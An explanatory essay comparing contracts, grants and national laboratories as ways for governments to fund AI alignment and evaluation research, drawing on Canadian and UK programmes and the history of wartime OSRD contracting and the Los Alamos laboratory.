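# Contracts, National Laboratories or Open Grants: How Governments Should Organise Alignment Research

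## What is a government choosing between?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Evaluation, a related field, is testing what an AI system can do and how it behaves, including dangerous abilities and failures of safeguards. AI companies do both, and several governments now pay for both. A government has three main options. It can contract universities and firms to do specified research, run laboratories, or award grants to researchers who propose their own projects, usually after other researchers in the field have ranked the proposals (peer review). The United States tried all three on a large scale during and after the Second World War, and historians and economists have studied how each worked.

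In November 2024, Canada's industry ministry had C$50 million over five years for a new Canadian AI Safety Institute and had to choose who would do the research. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes how the ministry split the work between two streams of funding. One goes to CIFAR, a research charity, which funds investigators to pursue their own questions. The other pays for projects that the government directs and its National Research Council carries out, on priorities such as cybersecurity.

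CIFAR received C$27 million, just over half of the initial budget, and in 2025 it awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Early awards were typically small, including ten one-year grants of C$100,000, each supporting up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads one of these ten projects, which studies the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions (CKPG Today, 2025, *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*). In June 2026 the government promised the institute a second C$50 million (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*), so the ministry now has to make the same decision again.

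### Five kinds of work

A government budget for "AI safety" can cover more than alignment. The Canadian programme's aims, as Davidson lists them, range from addressing algorithmic bias and disinformation to preventing the loss of human control over autonomous systems, and one of the programme's projects helps civil society groups detect coordinated disinformation. Tasks within alignment and evaluation also differ in what researchers need before they can start.

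Some tests need classified knowledge. To judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which technical details in its answers are correct, and governments keep many of those details secret. The tester therefore needs a security clearance and a secure place to work.

An outside tester needs the developer's permission, called pre-release access, to examine a model before its release, even if the tester has a security clearance. A developer that grants this access exposes its trade secrets and launch plans to the tester.

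Anyone with enough computing power and competent engineers can experiment on models that are available to rent or download, without a clearance or special permission. The Vector Institute in Toronto, for example, used money from the Canadian programme to assess the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models.

Theoretical work mostly needs people and time. For example, researchers try to work out what a training method can guarantee about a system's behaviour in situations the training never covered. The UK Government's notice for its grant programme, *The Alignment Project*, calls for contributions from fields as different as cognitive science, learning theory and information theory. Few people in those fields work for an AI company or a security agency.

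The last kind is shared testing tools, the software and sets of test problems that many teams use. They need maintenance for years after the first version, so a one-year grant to two postdoctoral researchers suits them poorly.

### Why companies' own spending is not enough

AI companies already employ alignment researchers, so a finance minister may fairly ask why taxpayers should pay for more. The standard economic answer, from Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962, is that markets supply too little research. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, summarise three features of research that cause this. Research is indivisible, meaning that a discovery costs the same to make whether one company uses it or a hundred do. Its value is hard for a company to capture, because rivals benefit without paying. Its results are also uncertain, which deters private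 investors.

Companies recover part of the value of alignment research, since customers will pay for a model that does what they ask. The UK Government made a related point when it launched its alignment fund, calling lack of trust one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. The economic argument applies to the rest: theory that every rival can read, tools that every rival can use, and tests whose most likely effect is to delay the company's own product. Vannevar Bush, who led American war research, wrote in 1945 that basic science "will not receive the attention it requires if left to industry". A company also has a stake in the result when it tests its own model, which is a reason outside Nelson and Arrow's framework not to leave evaluation to industry.

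Nobody has measured the size of the shortfall well. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government research body), called alignment one of the most "under-resourced" challenges of the time, but he was speaking at the launch of a fund that his own institute runs. The institute counted more than 800 applications to the fund's first round and announced 60 grantees. Those numbers show that many researchers want the money, but they are weaker evidence of how many rejected projects deserved it.

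Gross and Sampat also argue that the standard theory is a poor guide in a crisis, which they define as "an immediate, extreme threat to human life, prosperity, or freedom". A funder in a crisis wants applied results quickly, so it will coordinate teams closely and pay several of them to work on the same problem in parallel, which would look wasteful in normal times. Much of the disagreement over how to organise alignment research is about whether the situation is a crisis in this sense. An official who expects dangerous systems within two years has reason to direct the work, while one who expects decades of slow progress has more reason to fund basic research and let researchers choose its direction.

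### Buying research and supporting it

US law distinguishes the main forms of payment by their purpose. Under the United States Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), an agency must use a procurement contract when its principal purpose is to acquire property or services "for the direct benefit or use of the United States Government". It must use a grant when its principal purpose is to support a recipient's work for a public purpose authorised by law and it does not expect to be substantially involved in that work. If it does expect substantial involvement, it must use a cooperative agreement.

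An agency is plainly making a purchase when it pays for a classified test whose report only officials will read, and supporting research when it funds a published proof about learning algorithms. A testing tool that the agency will use itself and hopes everyone else will use too could be either. The agency decides which purpose is the principal one. The statute also lets it choose a contract whenever it judges one appropriate "in a specific instance". There is no matching clause for grants, although the White House budget office can exempt a transaction or a whole programme from the statute. When several programmes fund a project, the agency may use different forms of agreement for different parts.

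A research contract is an agreement under which the government buys specified research and can direct, change or end it. The specification can be loose. *Research and Development Contracting* (2025), a part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, is based on the premise that nobody can describe most research methods precisely in advance. Officials choose contractors mainly for their ideas and technical competence, and price does not usually decide the award. The government has traditionally reimbursed the contractor's costs, because setting a fixed price would require an estimate that neither side can make. The contractor must hand over scientific and technical reports.

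With a grant, the recipient proposes and largely directs the research. Officials influence it mostly before the work starts, when they write the call for proposals and choose among the applicants. A cooperative agreement has the same purpose as a grant, but officials stay involved during the project.

Contracts and grants have fairly similar rules on who owns inventions. Since the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities, nonprofits and small businesses have been able to take title to inventions made with federal money under either arrangement, while the government keeps a licence. But alignment research yields few patents. It mostly produces papers, code, test problems and records of model behaviour, so the clauses on data and publication matter more than those on inventions.

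Two other forms fall outside this scheme. One is the "other transaction", a US agreement for research or prototypes that is exempt from most procurement rules. An agency needs specific authority from Congress to use one. The agency and its partner then negotiate many of the terms that a standard contract would fix, including ownership.

A CRADA, or cooperative research and development agreement, allows a US government laboratory and an outside party to do research together. It is legally distinct from a cooperative agreement. Under the United States Code, the laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but may not pay its partner, while the partner may contribute money. The partner can keep title to inventions made solely by its own employees, and it has the option of an exclusive licence, in an agreed field of use, to inventions that laboratory staff make under the agreement.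 The government may not disclose the partner's trade secrets, and it can withhold commercially sensitive results for up to five years, or up to thirty in special cases. These terms suit a company that is willing to lend a model for testing and does not need public money.

### Laboratories

The researchers in an in-house laboratory are government employees. Their agency can set the problem, reassign the staff and stop the project without renegotiating anything, and the government owns the results.

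A national laboratory is a US government laboratory, usually owned by the government and run under contract by a university, firm or nonprofit. Its scientists usually work for the contractor. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a privately run body that works mainly for one government sponsor under special conflict-of-interest rules. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are also FFRDCs.

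The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* lets an FFRDC see more government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, than an ordinary contractor sees. In return, the center must be free of organisational conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor and not use its privileged position to compete with private firms. A sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years, but the regulation lets the sponsor renew it after a review. A sponsor that no longer needs a center can transfer it to another agency or close it, according to SamSearch's *Terminating an FFRDC*.

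| Form | Who picks the problem | Who employs the researcher | Who owns the results | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research contract | Agency | University or firm | Often the contractor; government has a licence | Agency |
| Grant | Researcher, within the agency's call | University or nonprofit | Usually the recipient; government has a licence | Agency, under the award's terms |
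| Cooperative agreement | Recipient, with the agency involved | Recipient | Usually the recipient; government has a licence | Agency, under the award's terms |
| Other transaction | Both sides, by negotiation | Usually the outside partner | Whoever the agreement names | Whoever the agreement names |
| CRADA | Laboratory and partner together | Each side employs its own | Divided by agreement | Either side, under the agreement's terms |
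| In-house laboratory | Agency | Government | Government | Agency |
| National laboratory | Agency and laboratory | Usually the operating contractor | Depends on the operating contract | Agency |
| FFRDC | Sponsor, with the center's advice | Center's operator | Depends on the contract | Sponsor |

The three options overlap more than the table suggests. A US agency that sends work to "its" national laboratory is usually using a contract, because only one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories has a federal workforce. The rules for FFRDCs are part of the regulation on research contracting. Canada's two streams also overlap. CIFAR explained when it recruited members that the council guiding its grants includes representatives of the National Research Council, so the government laboratory has a say in the investigator-led stream. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global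 AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects draw up to C$165,000 a year through a fund led from Britain. The answers to the table's four questions therefore predict more about a project than its legal form does.

### Four criteria

Speed is the time from a decision to pay for research to a finding that someone can use. The evidence for it is the dates on which the funder invited proposals, signed the agreement and received the first result. Canada launched its institute on 12 November 2024, and CIFAR announced the first ten grants on 4 June 2025, a little under seven months later. That interval measures only how long the money took to reach researchers, and the research itself can still be slow. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran most contracted American war research from 1941, worked fast, but Gross and Sampat point out that it also had ample funds,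 access to much of the country's best scientific talent and contractors with patriotic motives. Its speed therefore should not be credited to contracts alone.

Secrecy is the ability to protect classified knowledge and companies' confidential material while still getting findings to the people who must act on them. Recorded leaks are evidence of failure, and so are findings kept secret after the reason for hiding them has passed. The best evidence of success is that developers hand over unreleased models and security agencies share what they know. Legal permission to share is weaker evidence. In October 2026 the British and Canadian governments agreed to improve their exchange of information on AI security, using the Five Eyes intelligence alliance's channels for sensitive reporting, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their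 Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). University researchers on a grant would not normally see information shared through these channels.

Talent means the ability to attract and keep researchers whom AI companies also want to hire. Pay gaps, unfilled posts, time to hire and staff turnover are all relevant, as is what people do after they leave. Headcounts alone can mislead, because an institution may fill every post with people whom leading AI companies would not have hired. Under the early Canadian grants, a project that hires two postdoctoral researchers has at most C$50,000 from the grant for each of them, before it buys any computing. Such a grant can support an academic who already wants to study alignment, but it will rarely draw an engineer away from a leading AI company.

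Capture occurs when research choices or findings are skewed towards the interests of a contractor, industry, discipline or political office. It is the hardest of the four to observe, because there is no record of the questions nobody asked. Strong evidence would be a document showing that a funder altered or suppressed a finding, or a consistent difference between the results of dependent and independent teams studying the same system. Money from an interested party is a reason to look for capture, not proof of it. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million in the British alignment fund, about a fifth, but that share by itself does not show whether the company influenced which projects won. Capture can also occur without company money. The US rules encourage long relationships between an FFRDC and its sponsor because continuity attracts good staff, but a center that depends on one agency's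 money has an obvious reason to avoid findings that would embarrass that agency.

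## How did the wartime contracts with universities and firms work?

OSRD grew out of a one-page proposal that Vannevar Bush took to President Roosevelt on 12 June 1940. Bush ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organisation, and had earlier been dean of engineering at MIT. He had the backing of MIT president Karl Compton, Harvard president James Conant, and Frank Jewett, who headed both Bell Labs and the National Academy of Sciences. France was collapsing, and the four expected the United States to enter the war with outdated weapons. They wanted a committee of civilian scientists with its own money for military research, and Roosevelt approved it.

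The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) was created on 27 June. It was formally part of the Council of National Defense, an inactive group of cabinet secretaries dating from 1916. The historian Larry Owens explains in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (1994) that this was a quick way to give the committee contracting powers and access to presidential funds. The committee's orders allowed it to do research itself or contract it out, and it chose to contract it out at its first meeting on 2 July.

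Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, call that choice radical for its time. Outside agriculture, the federal government had paid for very little research beyond its own laboratories. Earlier plans to fund outside research had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and officials had to account for taxpayers' money. The NDRC started more than 200 contracts in its first year. But its job ended once it had shown that a weapon was feasible, it had no medical programme, and it coordinated poorly with the military's own researchers.

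An executive order of 28 June 1941 created OSRD to fill these gaps, with Bush as director and funding from Congress. NDRC became the branch for weapons, and a new Committee on Medical Research (CMR) handled medicine. At its peak OSRD had about 1,500 staff, of whom 850 were full-time and paid. The scientists who led its divisions were typically volunteers, whom universities and companies in effect lent to the government. Under the order, committee members could claim expenses but received no salary. Some of them ran institutions that held large contracts, an obvious conflict of interest.

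### One contract from start to finish

A weapons project usually began with a military need. The idea for meeting it could come from the Army or Navy, an Allied government or OSRD's own scientists. Each NDRC division had sections, small groups of specialists responsible for one subject. A section turned the idea into a proposal that set out the work, possible contractors, cost and duration. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision and could approve urgent requests immediately. Bush later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes had started in the sections, where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field.

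Medical projects usually began with a laboratory's own proposal. More than thirty committees of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, reviewed these proposals and gave each a letter grade. CMR usually funded what the reviewers recommended, and when nobody proposed work on a problem it cared about, its members approached suitable researchers. So OSRD awarded hundreds of contracts through peer review, a method most people now associate with grants.

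In the summer of 1940, NDRC surveyed universities to find contractors for weapons work and compiled a directory of their facilities, staff and current research, which officials called "the Bible". They looked for the institution that needed the fewest new people, buildings and instruments, and did not hold an open competition on price. Bush defended this in a December 1945 letter to Senator Harley Kilgore, which Owens quotes. He argued that competitive bidding was impossible because nobody can specify or price research in advance, which is also the premise behind today's purchasing rules. The contractor was paid for applying its skill and reporting the results, "regardless of whether he succeeds in resolving his research problem".

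Contractors normally started work before signing a contract. OSRD could review a project within a week and then send a letter of intent, which let the contractor begin weeks or months before the lawyers had finished. The contract required the contractor to study a stated problem and deliver a final report by a stated date, but did not prescribe a method. It was short, often six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work went well. Officials could therefore drop a weak project by letting its contract expire.

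*Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) concludes that OSRD was in effect buying research services, not any particular output. The historian Daniel Fox called the agreements "part contract and part grant". An OSRD scientist had about as much freedom to choose methods as a modern grant holder, but much less freedom to choose problems.

OSRD's divisions and liaison officers from the Army and Navy did most of the day-to-day supervision. The officers passed on information, arranged field tests and helped move finished devices into production. They also changed posts often, a problem that OSRD never fully solved. CMR held meetings of its investigators and circulated progress reports that were not confidential, and reviewers advised it on which projects to speed up or end. Weapons research had tighter rules, and divisions shared with one another only what the work required. Divisions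 also fought over projects that crossed their boundaries, such as the use of radar to aim guns. In one dispute OSRD set up a joint venture between divisions, and in another Bush imposed a decision.

The last step was to get the device into use. An Engineering and Transition Office looked for a manufacturer that could make enough copies for a field test, which might mean one radar set or several thousand rockets. The tests often went wrong because military testers without expert help misused the equipment or drew false conclusions, so OSRD began sending scientists into the field with their devices. These scientists also had to stop military units from rejecting a device after one early fault, or from using it for jobs it could not do.

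### Costs and patents

OSRD reimbursed costs on a principle of "no gain, no loss". Direct costs, such as a physicist's salary, were easy to identify, but nobody could say exactly how much of a university's spending on heating, accounting and libraries supported a given project. OSRD therefore added an allowance for overhead, which was new in federal research funding. According to the popular-science site Hayadan, the allowance was initially 50 percent of direct labour costs for universities and 100 percent for companies.

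These were rough rates, and large contractors later negotiated their own terms. MIT kept the 50 percent rate for its smaller contracts but negotiated ceilings on its overhead payments. It settled the full amount only at the end of the war, through a separate overhead contract.

Patents caused more trouble, because NDRC's original clause, known as the "short form", let the government decide whether to patent an invention and who would own the patent. Several companies refused to sign. NDRC was asking them to move their best people, at cost, onto problems close to their normal business, in which they had already invested years and large sums of their own. Under the short form, a company could lose the right to use an invention its own employees had made, and the government could license it to a competitor.

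After long negotiations, NDRC wrote a second clause, called the "long form". It gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention and gave the government a permanent, royalty-free licence to use it for military and national defence purposes. NDRC had wanted a licence for all government uses, but the companies would not grant one. Contractors had to report every invention. If a contractor chose not to apply for a patent, the government could do so, and the contractor would receive a free, non-exclusive licence.

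OSRD used the short form where the government had paid for most of the equipment and staff, as at the big university laboratories, and for medical contracts. It converted its atomic contracts to the short form once a bomb looked possible. It used the long form for companies that brought valuable knowledge of their own. An AI company that lets a government examine an unreleased model is in a similar position, because the company already owned most of what the testers study before the agreement. The OSRD record suggests that such a company will bargain hard over what the government may do with the results, even during a war.

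Patent disputes persisted all the same. Owens found quarrels with General Motors and Raytheon in the files. In November 1947, more than two years after the war, OSRD was down to 14 staff and still had 260 contracts that it could not close because of patent matters.

### Where the money went

The Office of Scientific Research and Development's spending rose from $6.2 million in the year to mid-1941 to $142.5 million two years later. By mid-1946 it had spent more than $536 million, over $9 billion in 2022 prices. Gross and Sampat count more than 2,500 contracts, though the groups they list separately total nearly 2,200: about 1,500 from the National Defense Research Committee, 570 from the Committee on Medical Research and roughly 100 for atomic research.

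Most of the money went to a few institutions. MIT received 23.1 percent and Caltech 16.6 percent. The ten largest university contractors received 61.5 percent, while the ten largest companies received 12.5 percent. Western Electric, the largest company contractor, received $15.2 million, about a seventh of MIT's total. NDRC's leaders expected criticism for this concentration and accepted it, because spreading the money more evenly would have meant using institutions that were less ready to start.

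The averages combine two quite different kinds of contract. About 94 percent of MIT's money paid for a single radar laboratory, and 95 percent of Caltech's paid for work on rockets and guided missiles. These were new institutions created through a contract, with thousands of staff. Many of the remaining contracts paid a professor or a company team to work on one problem in an existing building.

### Radar and the proximity fuze

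Radar became OSRD's largest programme. The basic science was well known before the war, but existing equipment worked poorly at the microwave frequencies that military uses required. In autumn 1940 a British delegation under Sir Henry Tizard brought the cavity magnetron, a compact device that made microwave radar practical, to the United States. NDRC chose MIT for a new laboratory because MIT had a few people with microwave experience, could attract more, and was close to the ocean and Boston's airport for testing. The laboratory took the name Radiation Laboratory to hide its purpose.

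Research began on 10 November 1940 with about 20 scientists, several months before MIT had a final contract. By January the scientists were testing radar sets from the roofs of MIT buildings, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its aircraft. The laboratory eventually employed nearly 4,000 people and supported work on more than 100 radar systems.

NDRC mostly developed radar in sequence, with each set improving on the last. Because a radar system's parts had to work together, NDRC kept most of the work in one laboratory. It rejected a suggestion to divide the laboratory among several universities, on grounds of efficiency, coordination and security. It did move work on radar countermeasures, the jamming and deception of enemy radar, to a new laboratory at Harvard with about 800 staff. That work had different aims and stricter security.

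The Radiation Laboratory's scientists at first expected to give manufacturers a rough working model and leave production to them. This failed because few companies had experience with radar parts, and those few were already busy with other war orders. Companies then began sending engineers to MIT to learn about a device and prepare drawings. Later, these engineers often stayed with a project from beginning to end. The laboratory's scientists also went to military bases, where they trained operators and worked out how to use radar in combat.

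The proximity fuze was a narrower task than radar because the scientists were developing one kind of device rather than a family of systems. The fuze used radio waves to set off a shell within a certain distance of its target, so gunners no longer needed a direct hit on an aircraft or a V-1 flying bomb. OSRD gave the fuze its own section outside the numbered divisions and authorised $26.4 million for it. As with radar, OSRD created a central laboratory to lead the work, the Applied Physics Laboratory, which was run by Johns Hopkins University. Gross and Sampat rank the fuze among OSRD's most important military results.

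### Penicillin and malaria

OSRD's medical branch spent far less and relied more on coordination. In 1941 the Oxford scientist Howard Florey came to the United States for help with penicillin, which his laboratory had purified but could not make in large amounts. The branch backed efforts to grow more penicillin from mould and, at the same time, efforts to work out the molecule's structure and synthesise it.

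| Programme | OSRD contracts | Value | How OSRD organised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 183 | $156.9 million | Central laboratory, with related projects elsewhere |
| Natural penicillin | 36 | $2.4 million | Companies funded production; OSRD paid for clinical tests |
| Synthetic penicillin | 18 | $0.4 million | Companies and universities shared findings |
| Malaria | 78 | $4.8 million | Many laboratories, with a shared system for testing and reporting |

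The obstacle for natural penicillin was production, which the companies paid for themselves. CMR persuaded reluctant firms such as Merck, Squibb and Pfizer to take part, passed information between them, helped them get scarce equipment and negotiated antitrust waivers so they could cooperate. It also took charge of clinical testing. Hospitals received free penicillin in exchange for detailed case reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. When production needed to expand much further, another agency, the War Production Board, led the work and recruited 20 firms.

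Companies made about 40 million units of penicillin a month in 1942, enough to treat roughly 40 patients. By June 1945 they were making nearly 650 billion a month, enough for some 650,000. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1. OSRD's contracts paid for only a small part of this, but its tests gave companies and the military good reason to believe the drug was worth making.

The synthetic programme failed during the war, and OSRD closed it once natural production had succeeded. The programme may also have slowed natural production, because some companies allegedly hesitated to build large fermentation plants that a cheap synthetic drug would have made worthless. Parallel funding protects a government against choosing the wrong method, but it can discourage the private investment that each method needs. The wartime chemistry helped later researchers develop useful semi-synthetic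 penicillins in the 1950s.

Malaria research became urgent when Japan seized Java in 1942 and cut off nearly all American supplies of quinine, the standard treatment. CMR funded research on atabrine, an existing German drug with unpleasant side effects, and also searched widely for a replacement. Its researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. This work was easy to divide among laboratories, as long as they did not repeat one another's work and tested compounds in the same way. CMR therefore paid for standard test procedures and a central survey of results.

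Companies owned many of the compounds, so sharing was harder to arrange. The survey let companies submit information in confidence, which caused arguments throughout the war. William Mansfield Clark, who led the programme, wanted to protect the companies, while Bush and the head of CMR wanted wider disclosure. Many companies never signed a formal contract, perhaps because of the short-form patent clause. The final survey still covered compounds from more than 100 firms and institutions.

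The search produced chloroquine, which became a major malaria treatment but came too late for the war. Soldiers took atabrine instead, after researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective, and malaria cases fell sharply by 1944. The most useful wartime result was thus a careful evaluation of an existing drug. Some of the medical programme's OSRD contracts also paid for unethical tests on prisoners and people in institutions, which would not be allowed today.

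OSRD paid for parallel approaches when nobody could tell which would work and a delay would do serious harm. In atomic research, for example, it funded several ways of producing bomb material before the Army took over in 1943. In radar, the magnetron had already solved the largest problem, and the laboratory learned more from improving one design than it would have from starting several.

### Long-run effects

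Gross and Sampat looked for lasting effects of this spending in *America, Jump-Started* (2023). They gathered data on all OSRD-funded inventions and grouped American patents into clusters, each covering one technology field in one county. They measured the share of each cluster's wartime patents that came from OSRD-funded work. They then compared how patenting changed from before the war to decades afterwards in clusters with larger and smaller shares.

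Clusters with more OSRD funding grew faster, and the difference lasted until at least the 1970s. *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023), by the think tank ITIF, reports the main estimate from a July 2023 version of the study, which is that a doubling of the OSRD share was associated with about 30 percent more patents by 1970. *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), a summary of an earlier version by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, reports that a doubling of OSRD patents was associated with 60 to 65 percent more local activity in communications and electronics manufacturing. According to the NBER summary, the war effort set off a process in which companies and skilled people drew in others, though it did not create these clusters from nothing.

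A fixed advantage, such as Boston's good universities before the war, would have raised patenting in both periods and so would not explain the change. An advantage that was about to grow anyway is harder to rule out, because OSRD deliberately chose the institutions that were most ready to work on new technology, and some of them might have pulled ahead without it. Later military spending also complicates the result. If the Navy kept buying research from a laboratory that OSRD had built, the patents of 1970 partly reflect the Navy's money. That may count as an effect of the wartime programme, but not of the wartime contracts alone.

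Patents are also an incomplete measure of what OSRD produced. Its researchers reported nearly 8,000 inventions but obtained only about 3,000 patents, and they wrote more than 10,000 technical reports.

A more basic limit is that the study cannot show whether contracts work better than grants or government laboratories, because it cannot separate the effect of the contracts from the effect of the money. It compares places that received more OSRD money with places that received less, and all of that money came through contracts. It does not include similar places where the government spent the same amount through grants or on its own laboratories. The study is still good evidence that a large, directed research programme can change where and what people invent.

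Gross and Sampat estimate that OSRD's total spending was ten to a hundred times what the whole federal government had previously invested in research. Urgency also helped. By October 1941, before the United States had entered the war, OSRD research already involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists and 52 percent of its leading chemists. Once conscription had taken more than ten million men, nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in uniform. Young researchers also had a personal reason to stay, because OSRD had an office that handled draft deferments for its contractors' employees.

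OSRD also had a customer ready to use its results: the military, which by 1945 had ordered more than $3 billion of radar equipment, about twenty times what OSRD spent on radar research. The Army could order its units to install a new radar set and train people to operate it. Alignment research has no equivalent customer. The organisations that would have to adopt a better training method are mostly private companies, and a research contract with a university doesn't let the government make them use it.

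Much of the evidence about OSRD's procedures comes from its own people. Irvin Stewart, who wrote its administrative history, had been its executive secretary, and James Phinney Baxter was its official historian. Gross and Sampat rely on both but warn that such authors may have had policy aims. Claims that the system worked smoothly therefore deserve more doubt than dates, contract terms and budgets, which such aims are unlikely to have distorted.

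### Owens's criticism

Owens gives a less flattering account, based on the agency's contract files and Bush's letters. He accepts that contracts let Bush mobilise quickly, but argues that they also defeated Bush's postwar aim of a limited research system under firm civilian control. OSRD managed research from Washington but left the work to private institutions. Owens traces this approach to "associationalism", a political idea of the 1920s that government should act through cooperation with private organisations rather than build large agencies of its own. In his view, it encouraged an uncontrolled spread of deals between public agencies and private contractors, and civilians lost control of them.

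Some of the problems appeared during the war. Naval officers resented civilian advice, and Owens cites a study by Montgomery Meigs which found that this conflict slowed the campaign against submarines. In one project on ships' combat information centres, researchers preferred to send reports to the Navy without first getting approval from their OSRD superiors. This may have been sensible, but it shows how little control Washington sometimes had over work it funded. Owens's impression from the files was that engineering often mattered more than science, and that the ability to move comfortably among universities, government, the military and industry mattered most.

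Part of this criticism is about decisions that other people made later. Bush proposed a single civilian agency to fund basic research after the war. Congress debated this for five years, and in the meantime the armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health took over the funding. OSRD's contracts made that outcome easier but did not require it. Owens's own notes show that only about a quarter of OSRD's end-of-war programme had passed to the military by early 1946. Bush also warned in 1945 against carrying wartime methods into peacetime.

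Owens's argument also depends on how well a different system would have worked, which is hard to know. In 1940 most of the scientists and equipment that Bush wanted were in universities and companies. A government that used only its own laboratories would have had to hire those people and put up buildings first, whereas the Radiation Laboratory was testing radar within three months. Owens himself says that OSRD did better than the War Industries Board, its nearest equivalent in the First World War, partly because it started early and could sign contracts.

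His point about control is harder to answer. Budget officials wrote in 1944 that OSRD owed its success largely to its independence. That independence depended heavily on Bush's direct access to Roosevelt, which no later director could inherit. The Applied Physics Laboratory and Caltech's Jet Propulsion Laboratory still exist, but they needed new sponsors once OSRD closed. A government that sets up a temporary office to buy alignment research should therefore decide at the start who will take over its contracts and whether that successor will employ people who can judge the work. Bush wanted central oversight of defence research, a concern that Owens finds throughout OSRD's files and especially in its postwar planning. In December 1945 Bush warned the military's weapons committee against an "uncoordinated scramble between services".

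## What did national laboratories add to contracts?

OSRD gave up its atomic research in the middle of the war, once the work had become too big for a research agency. The work started slowly, according to Gross and Sampat. In 1940 at least two NDRC members doubted that a weapons committee should pay for nuclear physics, because atomic power looked many years away and good physicists were scarce. By May 1942 contractors were working on five ways to make material for a bomb. Three separated the rare form of uranium that splits easily, and two turned ordinary uranium into plutonium in a reactor. The scientists feared that Germany was ahead, so they proposed pilot plants for all five before anyone had shown that any of them worked.

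The Army's engineers took charge of building such plants. Their programme, the Manhattan Project, eventually cost about $2 billion, nearly four times OSRD's total spending. OSRD kept its atomic laboratory research until 1 May 1943, when it transferred that to the Army too. By then its atomic contracts were worth $19 million and involved nearly 50 contractors.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, kept using contracts. DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, and other companies ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. But the Army owned the sites, and Groves could settle disputes among all the contractors.

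### Why the bomb designers needed one site

The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago was at first responsible for the physics of the bomb, but its staff were busy with reactors. In June 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, became director of the bomb work. He stayed in California with a few theorists and tried to coordinate experiments at nine institutions, including Cornell, Stanford and Rice.

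By October the project's leaders had decided that this loose arrangement was inadequate. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, 1961) explains that even the basic measurements were "seriously hampered by the lack of an organization united in one locality", and that work on the weapon's mechanism would have been impossible without one. Hawkins wrote this official account in 1946 and gave Oppenheimer much of the credit for the laboratory's success, so his praise for the new arrangement deserves some skepticism. His criticism of the old arrangement is easier to believe, because the leaders acted on the same problem before anyone knew how the project would end.

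In November 1942 the Army chose a boys' school at Los Alamos, on a mesa in New Mexico, as the site for a laboratory. The designers needed a large proving ground, far from either coast, where they could work outdoors in winter. Other places met those conditions and were easier to reach, but the Army wanted isolation for secrecy. The planners expected a small project, but it grew to many times that size.

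The University of California operated the Los Alamos laboratory under contract. Pelfrey (2018) writes in *History's Coils* that the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence had urged the university to join the war effort. The university mostly employed the staff and bought supplies, and the government kept the university's name secret until September 1945. Oppenheimer directed the research. In the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*, written on OSRD letterhead, Groves and Conant (1943) notified him of his duties as scientific director. Groves had wanted to make the scientists Army officers, but several physicists he needed objected. The university contract let him employ them as civilians on a military site.

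According to Hawkins, physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers had to solve problems that nobody could foresee and have the design ready when the plutonium and uranium arrived. They had to talk to one another freely, so Oppenheimer's staff resisted the usual military practice of giving each unit only the information it needed.

### The turn to implosion

The designers considered two ways to set off the bomb. In a gun-type bomb, a charge fires one piece of nuclear material into another. In an implosion bomb, explosives squeeze the material from all sides. The gun looked simpler and got most of the effort, while Seth Neddermeyer tested implosion in relative obscurity. Late in 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann visited and argued that much faster compression would work better and need less material. According to the Department of Energy's history of the project, his argument excited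 Oppenheimer, who put the chemist George Kistiakowsky in charge of implosion. Neddermeyer did not get along with William Parsons, the head of weapons engineering.

Then measurements of plutonium from the Oak Ridge reactor showed that it contained a second isotope, which would start the reaction before the two pieces in a gun-type bomb came together. On 17 July 1944 the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun. Hanford's plutonium would be useless for the war unless implosion worked, which seemed unlikely.

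Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory almost at once. Robert Bacher led a new division that experimented with implosion and designed the bomb, and Kistiakowsky led another that worked on the explosives. Hans Bethe continued to lead the theorists, and Parsons concentrated on building and delivering the weapon. The first implosion device exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, one day short of a year after the decision.

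If the work had still been spread over nine institutions, officials would have had to amend or end contracts, find explosives specialists and persuade universities to give up staff. Oppenheimer could simply move people within the laboratory. A small group there had kept working on the less promising method, so there was already a project for them to join.

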